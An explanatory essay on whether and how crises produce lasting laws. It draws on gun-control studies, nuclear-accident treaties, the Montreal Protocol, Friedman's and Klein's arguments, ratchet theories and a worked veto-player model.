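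The vote study does not rule out that a whole legislature shifted in the same direction. Chen and Kappelman adjust each state's scores every year to fit a separate, stable measure of ideology, which would tend to remove a change shared by all of that state's legislators. They also study a later period than Luca and colleagues. Even so, the simplest reading of the two results is that a shooting changes what legislators spend their time on more than what they want. If so, the party in control when a crisis comes predicts the direction of new laws better than the crisis itself does.

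### Rampage shootings in Western Europe

American gun politics is unusual, so other countries are a useful comparison. In *Rampage Shootings and Gun Control*, Hurka compared 17 shootings in Western Europe between 1990 and 2010. Each took place in public, killed at least two people and involved a legally acquired gun, so critics could plausibly blame the gun laws. Twelve of the 17 led to a political debate about gun control, and six of those led to a change in the law within about a year.

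All six changes made the law stricter. Hurka argues that loosening gun laws is a serious response to gun violence only in the United States, and that European debates are usually between people who want stricter laws and people who want to keep the existing ones. After a shooting, European campaigners for gun control therefore risked no change, while American campaigners also risked looser laws. Most of the European changes were also modest, such as a higher minimum age or a mental health check. Only the 1996 shooting at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland, led to a large-scale ban, of handguns.

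The number of deaths does not explain which shootings changed the law. In 2001, a licensed gun owner killed 14 people in the regional parliament of Zug, Switzerland, and the gun laws stayed the same. In 2006, a man in Antwerp bought a rifle, left the shop and killed a woman and a child. Belgium soon required authorisation for all firearms and introduced a waiting period.

Hurka found that shootings led to political debate about gun control in two ways. In the first, a party known for supporting gun control, often a green party, raised the issue, but only when no national election was near. Hurka suggests that parties feared appearing to exploit grief for votes. In the second, a shooting killed many people and received so much coverage that politicians could not avoid the subject, regardless of when the next election was due.

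A debate was more likely to end in a new law if opponents of reform were divided and the public kept up the pressure. After Dunblane, some Conservatives broke with their party early, and a campaign called Snowdrop pressed for a handgun ban. After a gunman killed 12 people in Cumbria in 2010, Prime Minister David Cameron rejected calls for change, no comparable campaign appeared, and media attention soon faded. In Finland, many people treated a school shooting at Jokela in 2007 as an isolated incident. That became harder to believe after a second shooting at Kauhajoki less than a year later, and stricter rules followed. The number of competing explanations for a shooting, such as violent games or bullying, made no consistent difference.

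These explanations are plausible, but they rest on few cases and on judgements that are hard to make independently of the result. For example, opponents tend to look more divided when they have just accepted a new law than when they have just blocked one. The main advantage of Hurka's comparison over most case studies is that it includes the 11 shootings after which no law changed.

### Economic crises and market reform

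Economic crises have also pushed governments in opposite directions. During the Great Depression, the United States created federal deposit insurance and a regulator for the stock market. New Zealand began to remove subsidies and controls after a currency crisis in 1984. Economists have often argued that crises help governments pass market reforms that interest groups would otherwise block. This is hard to test, because when a government does not reform, one can always say that its crisis was not bad enough.

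Allan Drazen and William Easterly proposed a way around this problem in *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2001). If crises lead to reform, countries in terrible condition should later do better than countries in merely bad condition, because only the first group will have been forced to act. Extreme figures usually become less extreme by chance, but chance alone should not make the worst countries overtake the others. They found this pattern for very high inflation and very large gaps between official and black-market exchange rates, but not for budget deficits, trade and payments deficits or shrinking economies. They measured countries' later performance rather than the laws they passed, so the results are only indirect evidence about legislation.

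In a study for the International Monetary Fund, Romain Duval, Davide Furceri and Jakob Miethe examined major changes to labour and product market rules in 26 advanced economies over about four decades, and found that reform was more likely in hard economic times. But *Policies in Hard Times*, by Gunes Gokmen, Tommaso Nannicini and colleagues, reports that after financial crises democracies on average neither opened nor closed their markets, while autocracies became less open, perhaps because their rulers wanted to keep powerful business interests on their side.

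The two studies cover different countries, crises and policies, so they do not directly contradict each other. High inflation may also be a special case, because nearly everyone suffers from it and the central bank can act without much new legislation. A bank failure leaves more room for disagreement, since one party can blame weak regulation and another can blame government guarantees that encouraged banks to take risks. Both parties then have a reason to legislate, and the crisis alone does not determine which one succeeds.

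## Whether change depends on proposals prepared before the crisis

The laws that follow a crisis may depend on the proposals that existed when it began. Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, argued this in the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reproduces the passage, in which Friedman wrote that only a crisis produces real change and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He concluded that economists like him had to develop alternatives to existing policy and keep them available until politicians wanted them. The writer Cory Doctorow calls Friedman a monster in Pluralistic's *Ideas Lying Around* (2023) but agrees with him on this point.

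Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change is too strong. Peel's income tax of 1842 came in peacetime, and the American tax cuts of 2017 took only an election. He included perceived crises, but this makes the claim almost impossible to disprove, since someone perceives a crisis before most reforms.

The claim about ideas is more useful, but it can mean several things. The weakest version is that somebody must have worked out a proposal before the crisis. A stronger version is that specialists must also have accepted the proposal, as in Kingdon's policy stream. A third version is that an existing organisation must be able to turn the proposal into a rule and carry it out. Signé describes an extension of Kingdon's framework by Howlett and others (2015) that allows for this by treating existing programmes and policy instruments as a separate stream.

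These versions lead to different advice. The first suggests writing a bill, the second suggests spending years persuading specialists, and the third suggests helping to build an agency.

### Ideas that define the crisis

Friedman takes the crisis as given and asks which ideas people use to deal with it. The political economist Mark Blyth argues in *Great Transformations* (2002) that ideas also shape what people think the crisis is. In his account, nobody in a severe slump knows the cause, so nobody can put sensible probabilities on what will happen next. Workers and employers can't tell which policy would serve their interests until they have adopted some theory of the cause.

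Blyth illustrates the point with two textbook equations in a later chapter, *The End of Social Purpose?* The first is *MV* = *PQ*, where *M* is the amount of money, *V* is how often each unit changes hands, *P* is the price level and *Q* is output. The equation is true by definition, but it becomes a theory if one assumes *V* is constant. Suppose *M* is 50 and *V* is 2, so total spending is 100. If the government doubles *M* and the economy can't produce any more, prices double. On this view, inflation is the government's fault, and the remedy is to stop adding money.

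The second equation is *Y* = *C* + *I* + *G*, which divides national income into consumption, investment and government spending. Suppose these are 70, 20 and 10, and businesses lose confidence and halve their investment. Income falls from 100 to 90, then falls further as people who have lost their jobs spend less. In this explanation the market is at fault, and Keynes argued that because nothing guarantees a recovery, the government should spend the missing 10. A group that persuades people to explain the crisis with one of these equations has won much of the argument about the remedy.

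This is hard to test because whichever theory won will look afterwards like the one that defined the crisis. The 2008 financial crisis is a useful check. Blyth thinks it created enough uncertainty for a new economic order based on full employment. Keynes's ideas were available, but central banks pumped money into the financial system and revived the old order instead. Even on Blyth's account, a suitable idea and a suitable moment were not enough. The central banks could act within days, which fits the version of Friedman's thesis about organisations better than the version about proposals.

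### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Two nuclear accidents seven years apart offer an unusually good test, because much the same proposals came before the same organisation after both.

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody was injured, and little radiation escaped. By then, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, had been preparing for accidents for two decades. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, traces this work from an assistance plan in 1959 to an agreement with four Nordic countries in 1963 and model agreements it circulated in 1967.

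The IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, recommended two binding conventions, one requiring countries to report nuclear accidents promptly and the other covering mutual assistance. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the agency's Board of Governors, which represents member states, rejected both because it thought clear guidelines would be enough. The agency published guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting in 1985.

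On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Fallout spread across Europe for two days before the rest of the world found out. The IAEA's official record, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), shows that the agency's Board called for two conventions on 21 May. Experts from 62 countries drafted them between 21 July and 15 August, and the General Conference adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Fischer calls this a speed record for agreements between governments.

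Norbert Pelzer, a scholar of nuclear law, explains in a review for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that the IAEA's staff gave the drafters working drafts and the guidelines of 1984 and 1985. So the guidelines that the Board had preferred to treaties after Three Mile Island helped produce the treaties after Chernobyl.

Preparation alone can't explain why the second attempt succeeded. In 1979, the IAEA already existed, its head, Eklund, was proposing the conventions, and leading experts wanted more cooperation on emergencies. The drafts were better by 1986, but the larger change was political. Fallout had landed on other countries, and the Soviet delay had shown that voluntary guidelines did not work. Eklund had identified the gap in international law at the time of Three Mile Island, and governments chose not to fill it with a treaty. The Option Space, a newsletter that compares disasters and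 the treaties that followed them, is therefore not quite right to argue that the accident revealed no gap.

The conventions were also weakened despite the preparation. The duty to report an accident applies only if radiation has crossed a border, or may do so, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Pelzer points out that the country where the accident happened decides whether this is so. In 1986, the Soviet Union denied that the release would harm other countries, so it could probably have not reported the accident without breaking the new convention. The assistance convention also ended up weaker than the IAEA's working draft. It lets a country ask for help and lets the country it asks refuse, as both could already do without a treaty.

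Still, the notification and assistance conventions both entered into force within a year, and Brazil used the assistance convention in 1987. The notification convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It has been widely adopted and has lasted, although it might not have required a report of the accident that led to it.

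Three Mile Island had larger effects inside the United States. After a presidential commission reported on the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning. Electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to inspect one another's plants and compare their performance. INPO was largely improvised, although its founders could draw on the navy's experience with reactors. When nuclear operators around the world created a similar association in 1989, after Chernobyl, they could use INPO as a ready-made model.

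### The ozone hole

People often cite the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as the best example of preparation before a crisis. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the layer. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments agreed on the protocol in September 1987. The Option Space argues that institutions, solutions and political support were nearly all in place when scientists discovered the hole.

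Diplomatic groundwork was already in place when the British paper appeared. The UN Environment Programme had organised years of talks, and governments had adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer two months earlier, in March 1985. The convention set no limits on CFCs, but it committed countries to cooperate on research and gave them a procedure for adding limits later.

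The substitutes for CFCs were less ready than the usual account suggests. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on them around 1980 and resumed it in 1986, when it estimated that they would take about five years to develop if regulation created a market. The original protocol required a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century, and governments agreed to a full phase-out only in 1990. They also set up the Multilateral Fund for poorer countries that year, although The Option Space counts it among the tools prepared in advance. Industry knew roughly what the substitutes would be, and the prospect of regulation gave it a reason to finish developing them.

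The ozone hole's role is also uncertain. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators set the hole aside because scientists had not yet explained it. The hole may still have made the public more willing to accept limits. But if Benedick is right, the protocol resulted more from the slow negotiations that began before the hole's discovery than from the shock of it.

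### Fukushima

The March 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. By then, the IAEA had more experience, more safety programmes and a binding Convention on Nuclear Safety from 1994. Yet its members responded with a voluntary action plan.

A stronger idea, making the IAEA's safety standards legally binding, had been available for decades. Fischer records that the IAEA's Board considered it in 1974 and decided to make the standards recommendations instead. Governments rejected binding standards again in the 1980s. In 1992, the group drafting the safety convention left the standards out because it feared writing into law technical rules that would soon need to change. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a narrower amendment to the convention that would have required countries to bring older plants closer to modern standards. Several governments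 opposed it, and in 2015 a conference issued a non-binding declaration instead.

The Fukushima accident changed German nuclear policy a great deal. A 2002 law had provided for a gradual end to nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the reactors in 2010, but after the accident it closed eight of them and set a 2022 deadline for closing the rest, close to the original timetable. Officials and companies had already worked with the phase-out plan, but Germany also had a large anti-nuclear movement. The case therefore fits Friedman's thesis but does not show how much the plan contributed to the result.

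| Event | What existed beforehand | Lead organisation | Harm to other countries | Main international result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Model assistance agreements | IAEA | None | Guidelines |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Detailed guidelines | IAEA | Widespread | Two binding conventions |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Framework convention, partly developed substitutes | UN Environment Programme | Global risk | Binding limits on CFCs |
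| Fukushima, 2011 | Existing treaties, repeatedly rejected idea of binding standards | IAEA | Limited | Voluntary action plan |

An experienced organisation was available in all four cases, so its presence can't explain why only two led to new binding rules. Cross-border harm matches the results better, but writers picked these famous cases partly because their outcomes were interesting, and four cases are too few to separate cross-border harm from other causes. A new treaty also had less to add after Fukushima, because the 1986 conventions already covered notification and assistance.

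The cases suggest that an organisation can help when governments are willing to act. The IAEA could call a meeting that both Cold War blocs would attend, its staff could draft a treaty, and it had services ready to expand. For example, it had been sending teams to review the operation of nuclear plants since 1983, and the number of these missions rose from 6 in 1986 to 11 in 1989.

### Old proposals and improvised ones

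Specialists produce proposals all the time, so almost any new law will resemble something they wrote earlier. In the United States, for example, members of Congress made 150 proposals to insure or guarantee bank deposits between 1886 and 1933, through the banking panics of 1893 and 1907, before Congress created a federal scheme. Much the same idea was available in 1907, but that crisis did not produce the law. A historian who starts from the 1933 law could miss this and see only a well-prepared idea that passed when a crisis came.

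A fair test has to include the proposals that failed. Suppose a field has 100 proposals, 10 of them fully drafted, and a crisis leads to four laws based on these proposals. We learn almost nothing from the fact that all four laws had precursors. But if two came from the 10 full drafts, those drafts succeeded 20 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent for the other 90. That would be evidence that preparation helps, though not conclusive evidence, because people put more work into proposals they expect to succeed.

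After Three Mile Island, Eklund and the experts made many recommendations at once, which allows a small comparison of this kind. The Board accepted more exchange of information and a larger programme of voluntary standards, but rejected the conventions. It was also wary of adding permanent staff and spending more from the regular budget. The proposals all had the same crisis and sponsor, but those that passed asked governments to give up less money or freedom. That seems to explain the difference better than how well each was prepared.

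The early New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression, drew partly on earlier work, although it is a common counterexample to Friedman. Roosevelt had called for "bold, persistent experimentation", and Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March 1933, five days after his inauguration, when few members had read it. But officials from Herbert Hoover's outgoing administration had done much of the drafting, and Hoover's Treasury had already been considering similar powers. The National Industrial Recovery Act, which let industries write codes on wages, hours and competition, was more improvised. It was put together that spring from several rival drafts, and the Supreme Court struck down its central part two years later.

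Whether these examples refute Friedman's thesis depends on what counts as a prepared idea. If a measure only has to draw on older ideas, even the Recovery Act qualifies, because business groups had called for industrial codes for years, but the thesis then rules out almost nothing. If the idea has to be a finished proposal, the Recovery Act and INPO are both evidence against the thesis. The most defensible version is that governments will improvise if they want to act and have nothing ready, but preparation makes a measure faster to adopt and more likely to resemble what its sponsors wanted.

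Expert acceptance of an idea may also matter in ways that a count of laws would miss, because officials can follow an idea that legislators have rejected. In 1946, despite the memory of the Depression, Congress declined to commit the American government to full employment by law. Blyth notes that full employment nevertheless became the central aim of economic policy after the war.

### Using a crisis to bypass consent

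The Canadian journalist Naomi Klein agrees with Friedman that prepared groups gain from crises, but objects to how they use this advantage. She argues in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) that radical market reforms are usually too unpopular to pass in normal times. After a coup, war or disaster, people are frightened and busy with survival, so a group with a plan can push it through before the public organises against it. Her examples include Chile after the coup of 1973, Russia in the 1990s and Iraq after the invasion of 2003.

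Klein also cites New Orleans, which Hurricane Katrina flooded in August 2005. In December, Friedman wrote that the destruction of the city's schools was a tragedy but also an opportunity to reform education. The Louisiana legislature had voted in November to let the state take over more than 100 of the city's schools. Most later became charter schools, which private operators run with public money. The local school board also dismissed thousands of employees.

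Blyth's history of the 1970s describes something similar without a disaster. *The Thousand Day Reich* (Crooked Timber, 2017) reads it as describing a deliberate effort by intellectuals and business leaders to change the post-war economic order. But Klein objects to groups that act before anyone can answer them, and a group that spends years trying to persuade people gives its opponents time to respond.

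The Swedish writer Johan Norberg replied in *The Klein Doctrine* (2008) that Klein had misrepresented Friedman, who opposed the invasion of Iraq. Norberg also argued that many market reforms took place in democracies and that crises often make government larger, as Friedman believed war does. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who was more sympathetic to Klein, wrote in a review that she oversimplified but that the economists she criticised had too. These replies weaken the claim that crises mainly serve free markets. They are less effective against the claim that a crisis lets organised groups avoid scrutiny, which could apply to any ideology. Much of the Patriot Act, for example, came from earlier drafts, and the act expanded state powers. Klein later hoped that climate change could become a "people's shock" that would help the left.

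Louisiana's voters had approved state takeovers of failing schools in 2003, so the plan for New Orleans schools had some democratic support before Hurricane Katrina. But the legislature broadened the definition of a failing school after the storm, while most of the city's residents were living elsewhere. Douglas Harris and Matthew Larsen of Tulane University later found that the reforms had substantially improved test scores and graduation rates. This is good evidence that the reforms worked, but it can't settle whether residents had a fair chance to reject them. The case for public consent is stronger for deposit insurance, which Congress had debated publicly for nearly fifty years before passing it in a crisis.

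## Why emergency measures can outlast the emergency

Legislators often keep emergency measures after a crisis ends, even though the original reason for them has usually ended too. Explanations range from changes in what voters will accept to the number of people who must agree to a repeal, and they lead to different predictions about which measures last.

### Taxes that people get used to

Peacock and Wiseman based their theory of the displacement effect on a conflict in what citizens want. People may favour better schools and pensions but oppose the taxes needed to fund them, and in settled times their idea of a reasonable tax rate changes little. Peacetime spending can therefore grow about as fast as the economy, but not much faster. A major war forces taxes above what people would previously have accepted, and afterwards they tolerate rates well above the old ones. Peacock and Wiseman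 compare this to a horse's saddle, which is harder to put on than to keep on.

Suppose voters want public services that cost 15 per cent of national income but will not pay more than 10 per cent in tax. During a war they pay 30 per cent. Afterwards they accept 18 per cent, which covers the services they wanted and leaves 3 per cent for war pensions and interest on the war debt. The war removed the 10 per cent limit, so the government could fund the services without having to persuade anyone that they were desirable.

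War can also change which services people want. Peacock and Wiseman call this the inspection effect, because in an emergency governments and citizens notice problems they had largely ignored. In their account, bombing in the Second World War made it necessary to replace Britain's voluntary hospital services, and the shared experience of the war increased support for state health care. Both led to the National Health Service.

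War debts and pensions could explain higher spending without any change in what people tolerate. Peacock and Wiseman therefore removed war-related and defence spending from their figures, and the plateaus remained. They also note that when Parliament debated the first Conservative budget after the Second World War, members argued more about who should gain or lose from the latest changes than about whether taxes should stay so far above their 1937 level. This suggests that voters had come to tolerate higher taxes, but nobody measured their tolerance directly before and after the wars. If the only evidence that people tolerate higher taxes is that they pay them, the theory nearly restates what it is supposed to explain.

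### Higgs's ratchet

Peacock and Wiseman's theory is mainly about taxes, while Higgs's covers more kinds of measures. Higgs divides each episode into five phases, beginning with pre-crisis normality, when government grows slowly. A crisis brings rapid expansion, followed by maturity, when the new controls are fully in place. Incomplete retrenchment follows, then post-crisis normality, when government keeps growing fast enough to stay above its old path.

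Higgs mainly wants to explain the growth of government's authority over economic decisions, which spending figures can miss. A government that hires more soldiers at market wages is doing more of what it already did. If it conscripts them, it is using a power over people's working lives that it does not normally use.

He suggests that governments choose conscription and similar controls partly to hide costs. Suppose an army needs 100,000 recruits and would have to offer $40,000 a year to attract them. Hiring them would cost taxpayers $4 billion a year. If the government drafts them at $15,000 each, the budget shows only $1.5 billion, and the conscripts bear the other $2.5 billion in lost pay. Voters who saw the full cost might turn against the war.

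Higgs disputes the common argument that markets move too slowly in an emergency. He argues that soldiers and steel do get to where the government wants them, so the obstacle to using markets can't be physical. For him, the question is whether taxes could raise enough to pay people to enlist and to sell steel, and he concedes that in a very large war they might not.

Hidden costs help explain why government grows in a crisis, but people should gradually discover them, so Higgs needs another reason why it doesn't fully shrink back afterward. His main answer is ideology, meaning people's beliefs about what government can and should do. During a crisis, citizens live under controls that critics had warned would lead to tyranny, but elections still take place and churches stay open, so the warnings seem exaggerated. Officials get better at running the controls, some people build careers around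 them, and nobody learns how a market would have coped. Many people come to like the new arrangement, or at least stop objecting to it.

Beliefs are hard to observe, and Higgs compares ideology to technological change, which economists often infer from growth in output they can't otherwise explain. Because an unexplained remainder could reflect almost anything, he proposes looking for direct evidence of beliefs in speeches, private papers and hearings. For example, if experience of gold controls in the First World War made politicians readier to abandon the gold standard in 1933, some of them should have mentioned it at the time.

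The effect of legal precedent is easier to trace. In 1916, Congress prevented a national rail strike by passing the Adamson Act, which gave railway workers an eight-hour day and in effect raised their pay. The Supreme Court upheld the act by five votes to four. In 1934, the Court relied partly on that decision when it upheld a temporary Minnesota law that allowed foreclosures on homes and farms to be postponed. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that an emergency creates no new power but "may furnish the occasion for the exercise of power". The ruling remained a precedent after the Minnesota law expired.

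A statute can also stay in force unused until the next crisis. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let the president control dealings in gold and foreign exchange. Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks in March 1933, more than fourteen years after the fighting in the First World War stopped. Someone looking in 1925 for wartime powers still in use could easily have missed it.

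Not every crisis has these effects. In the depression of the 1890s, President Grover Cleveland kept the United States on the gold standard because his administration believed in sound money, even though doing so hurt him badly politically. In *The Research Program of Robert Higgs*, a Mercatus Center commentary, the economist Christopher Coyne stresses that in Higgs's theory a crisis is not enough to expand government, because prevailing beliefs can either check or encourage its growth. This makes the theory more realistic but, like Kingdon's framework, hard to test unless researchers measure beliefs before they know the outcome.

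According to Mises Wire, much of Higgs's work follows the Austrian School, a tradition in economics that generally favours free markets. Samuels (1993), in *The Growth of Government*, objects that Higgs bases his explanation on a particular ideological view of law and the economy, and that this view is wrong about how far economic command and control extends. Samuels also criticises Higgs for not dealing properly with alternative explanations.

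Minnesota's law delaying foreclosures illustrates the difficulty. If a mortgage is seen as a private agreement, the law was a new intervention. But foreclosure also depends on the state, since a court orders it and a sheriff may remove the family from the farm. On that view, the government was already involved, and the law changed whose interests the government protected.

This is a serious objection to any claim about the total scope of government, because that total depends on what counts as intervention. It is a weaker objection to a claim that a particular emergency law is still in force, which people can check without agreeing on the proper role of the state.

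### Agencies, investments and blame

A more familiar explanation for persistence is that a measure gives some people a reason to keep it. The staff of an emergency programme know more about it than anyone else, and they are likely to tell legislators that it works. Some clients may also depend on it. Suppose a programme pays 1,000 firms $50,000 each and costs 50 million taxpayers a dollar each. Each firm has good reason to hire a lobbyist to defend the programme, but few taxpayers would write a letter to save a dollar.

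Higgs accepts this explanation but thinks it is incomplete. It barely covers court precedents, and an ambitious politician could become popular by exposing such a programme. He suspects that if nobody tries, it is partly because most voters do not mind. They receive something from the government themselves and see the firms' payments as a fair share.

In *Endogenous Ratcheting*, Novak (2025) combines interests and beliefs more closely, arguing that people who gained a privilege during a crisis mix self-interest with moral argument to protect the income that depends on it. For example, the owners of a mask manufacturer that won a guaranteed contract in a pandemic might want the money, but tell the public that cancelling the contract would betray nurses. Nurses and their supporters may then defend the contract without receiving any of the profit. Novak also argues that crises arise partly from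 the political system itself, not just from outside shocks. The account is plausible, but almost every programme has both an interest group and a moral argument behind it. A good test would include programmes that ended despite having both.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, shows how hard it is to tell a ratchet from a continuing need. Hall and Yonk summarise a study by Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March, who found that the federal government kept funding vaccine production after the emergency ended, although far fewer people were getting vaccinated. Denkyirah and March see this as evidence that the partnerships formed in the crisis survived it. But the virus was still circulating, so some of the spending may have been a response to the disease.

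Money already spent can also make it sensible to keep a measure that was originally a mistake. Suppose a law requires a scanner that costs $10 million to install and $1 million a year to run, lasts ten years, and prevents losses of $1.5 million a year. Ignoring interest, it costs $20 million and saves $15 million, so the government should not have required it. But once the scanner is installed, running it costs $1 million a year and saves $1.5 million, so removing it would be a second mistake. The best time to repeal the law is when the scanner wears out and has to be replaced. By then, however, firms that have bought scanners may support the law because it raises costs for new competitors.

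Fear of blame gives officials a reason to keep a safeguard even when its running costs exceed its benefits. Suppose ending an airport check would save $100 million a year but raise the yearly chance of a $2 billion attack by one percentage point. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so ending the check is worthwhile. But few passengers will thank the minister responsible for a shorter queue, and an attack could end that minister's career. In 2006, nearly five years after a man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives hidden in his shoes, American airports began requiring most passengers to take theirs off. The rule lasted until 2025. When officials dropped it, they cited better screening technology, which would also be their defence if anyone blamed them for a later attack.

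### A model with two veto players

A measure can outlast a crisis even if it creates no beneficiaries and changes nobody's beliefs, because repealing a law usually takes as much agreement as passing one. A simple version of political scientist George Tsebelis's veto-player theory explains this.

In a simple example, regulation ranges from 0 (none) to 10 (the strictest possible). The Senate's ideal is 2 and the House's is 6. The law changes only if both agree, and each accepts a change only if it brings policy closer to its ideal. Policy starts at 2. The House wants stricter regulation, but the Senate already has its ideal, so nothing changes.

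A crisis then moves the Senate's ideal to 5 and the House's to 9. Policy at 2 is now 3 points below the Senate's ideal, so the Senate will accept anything up to 3 points above it, or 8. The House will accept any increase. Several bargains are possible, but suppose they agree on 7, halfway between their new ideals.

When the fear fades, the Senate's ideal returns to 2 and the House's to 6. The Senate wants to return policy to 2, but the current policy of 7 is only 1 point from the House's ideal, so the House will reject anything below 5. Both chambers prefer 6 to anything higher, so they settle between 5 and 6. That is 3 to 4 points above the original policy, even though each chamber wants what it wanted before the crisis.

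A sunset clause changes this result, because policy returns to 2 when the crisis law expires. That is the Senate's ideal policy, so the Senate blocks renewal at any level. The chambers have the same preferences as before, but failure to agree now leaves policy at 2 instead of 7.

The model also implies that a moderate crisis law may be harder to relax than a severe one, which even its former supporters want to loosen. Call the House's ideal policy after the crisis *b* and the crisis policy *q*. If *q* is above *b*, the lowest policy the House will accept is 2 × *b* − *q*, which is as far below its ideal as the crisis policy is above it. With *b* at 6 and *q* at 7, that gives 5. If the chambers had gone to 8 in the crisis, the House would accept a policy as low as 4. If they had stopped at 5, it would accept no reduction, because 5 is already below its ideal.

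In the model, changed beliefs, new beneficiaries and fear of blame all keep ideals from returning fully to where they were. Suppose the Senate's ideal falls back only to 3. When a sunset clause returns policy to 2, policy is 1 point below the Senate's ideal, so the Senate will accept a new law of up to 4. The chambers then pass a weaker version of the measure, between 3 and 4. This may be one reason why, as Blackbourn found, sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws have rarely ended the measures. Fear of blame may be especially important for such laws, since voters can blame a legislator for letting a safeguard lapse as well as for repealing it.

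### When a ratchet should fail

The model implies that measures should be easier to reverse where there are few veto players. If the Senate could change the law alone, policy would rise from 2 to 5 in the crisis and return to 2 afterwards, and if the House could do so alone, policy would rise from 6 to 9 and return to 6. A British government with a secure majority is closer to being able to act alone than an American president who needs both chambers of Congress. Such a government can also pass crisis measures more easily, so it would probably both adopt and repeal more of them.

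Whether a measure outlasts the emergency also depends a lot on who pays for it and who gains from it. The table shows what happens to a crisis policy of 7 once the fear has passed.

| Situation after the crisis | Senate's ideal | House's ideal | Where policy settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideals return to normal | 2 | 6 | Between 5 and 6 |
| Organised groups that bear the cost win over the House | 2 | 4 | Between 2 and 4 |
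| New beneficiaries win over the House | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Ideals return to normal and the law expires | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The end of Britain's wartime income tax in 1816 fits these predictions. The tax fell on people with property, who were well represented in Parliament. It was due to expire after the war, so ministers had to ask the House of Commons to renew it. They offered to halve the rate, but the Commons refused by 37 votes. Because the tax had concentrated costs and also expired by default, this case can't show which factor mattered more.

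*The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs 2009) recommends changing how the public thinks government should act in an emergency, and changing government institutions so that poorly justified measures are harder to adopt. If a country makes the second change by adding a veto player, it will probably pass fewer bad measures, but the model implies that those it does pass will be harder to repeal. It could avoid this by requiring the veto player's consent only to adopt measures, not to repeal them, or by making emergency laws expire.

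The model assumes, among other important simplifications, that legislators do not look ahead. A Senate that expected its ideal to return to 2 might refuse to go as far as 7, or insist on a sunset clause. The ratchet in the model therefore depends on legislators misjudging what they will want later, or caring much more about the immediate danger.

The model also does not distinguish between a law that is in force and one that is in use. Congress sets much of the funding for federal agencies each year, so an agency's money may run out while its legal powers remain. Legislators who lack the votes to repeal a law can sometimes refuse to fund its enforcement.

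### Nuclear weapons and successive crises

The model includes only one crisis, but another may arrive before retrenchment is complete. The chambers would then start bargaining from 5 or 6 rather than 2. In *The Nuclear Ratchet* (2025), Coyne and Hall study this possibility in the case of American nuclear weapons. The United States began its bomb programme during the Second World War, partly because it feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered before the American weapon was ready, but by then the laboratories and factories existed. The Cold War with the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949, gave the government a new reason to keep and expand them.

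Two rival countries can also create successive crises for each other. Hall and Yonk describe a study by Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm of relations between the United States and China since the 1970s. Yonk and Stamm argue that each country treats the other's expansion as a crisis and expands in response, which leaves less opportunity for retrenchment than after a single war.

The American nuclear arsenal grew to about 31,000 warheads in the mid-1960s but has since shrunk to fewer than 4,000, so the Cold War arms race is a less clear example of the ratchet effect than it looks. Coyne and Hall try to explain both the growth and the decline, and they stress that ideology can restrain a government as well as encourage it to expand. They discuss this restraint in connection with the United States not having used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Beliefs about nuclear weapons may also have made a smaller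 arsenal more acceptable.

The decline also had practical causes. More accurate missiles made many older weapons unnecessary, so the reductions began during the Cold War. The steepest cuts came as it ended, when the threat had greatly diminished. Some cuts also needed few people's consent. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered most short-range nuclear weapons withdrawn from overseas bases and from ships without waiting for a treaty or a new law. This fits the prediction that measures are easier to reverse when there are few veto players.

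The weapons laboratories still exist, and the president still has the authority to order a nuclear strike. Whether the nuclear ratchet reversed therefore depends on whether one measures it by the number of warheads or by the institutions and powers behind them.

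## How often crisis measures have lasted

The world wars left government spending higher for decades, and some emergency powers have stayed in force for more than forty years. But governments removed most rationing, price controls and lockdowns, usually within a few years. Nobody seems to have made a full count of emergency measures, so the evidence comes from long-run spending figures, lists of particular powers and the histories of individual laws.

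### War and government spending

Statisticians can test whether a war raised spending permanently or temporarily. Suppose a war raises spending by 10 units. If the effect is permanent, spending stays 10 units above its normal path. If half of the effect fades each year, the excess falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5 units, and so on. Rasler and Thompson (1985), in *War Making and State Making*, applied such models to spending and tax figures for Britain from 1700, the United States from 1792, France from 1815 and Japan from 1878, in each case to about 1980. The largest and most intense wars, which they call global wars, tended to have permanent effects, while most other wars between states had temporary ones. Both war-related and civilian spending showed these effects.

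In *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, Henry and Olekalns (2010) looked for breaks in British government spending as a share of national output since 1836, without assuming that wars caused them. They found four, two of which coincided with major social upheavals. On this evidence, the displacement effect is real but explains only some of the lasting shifts.

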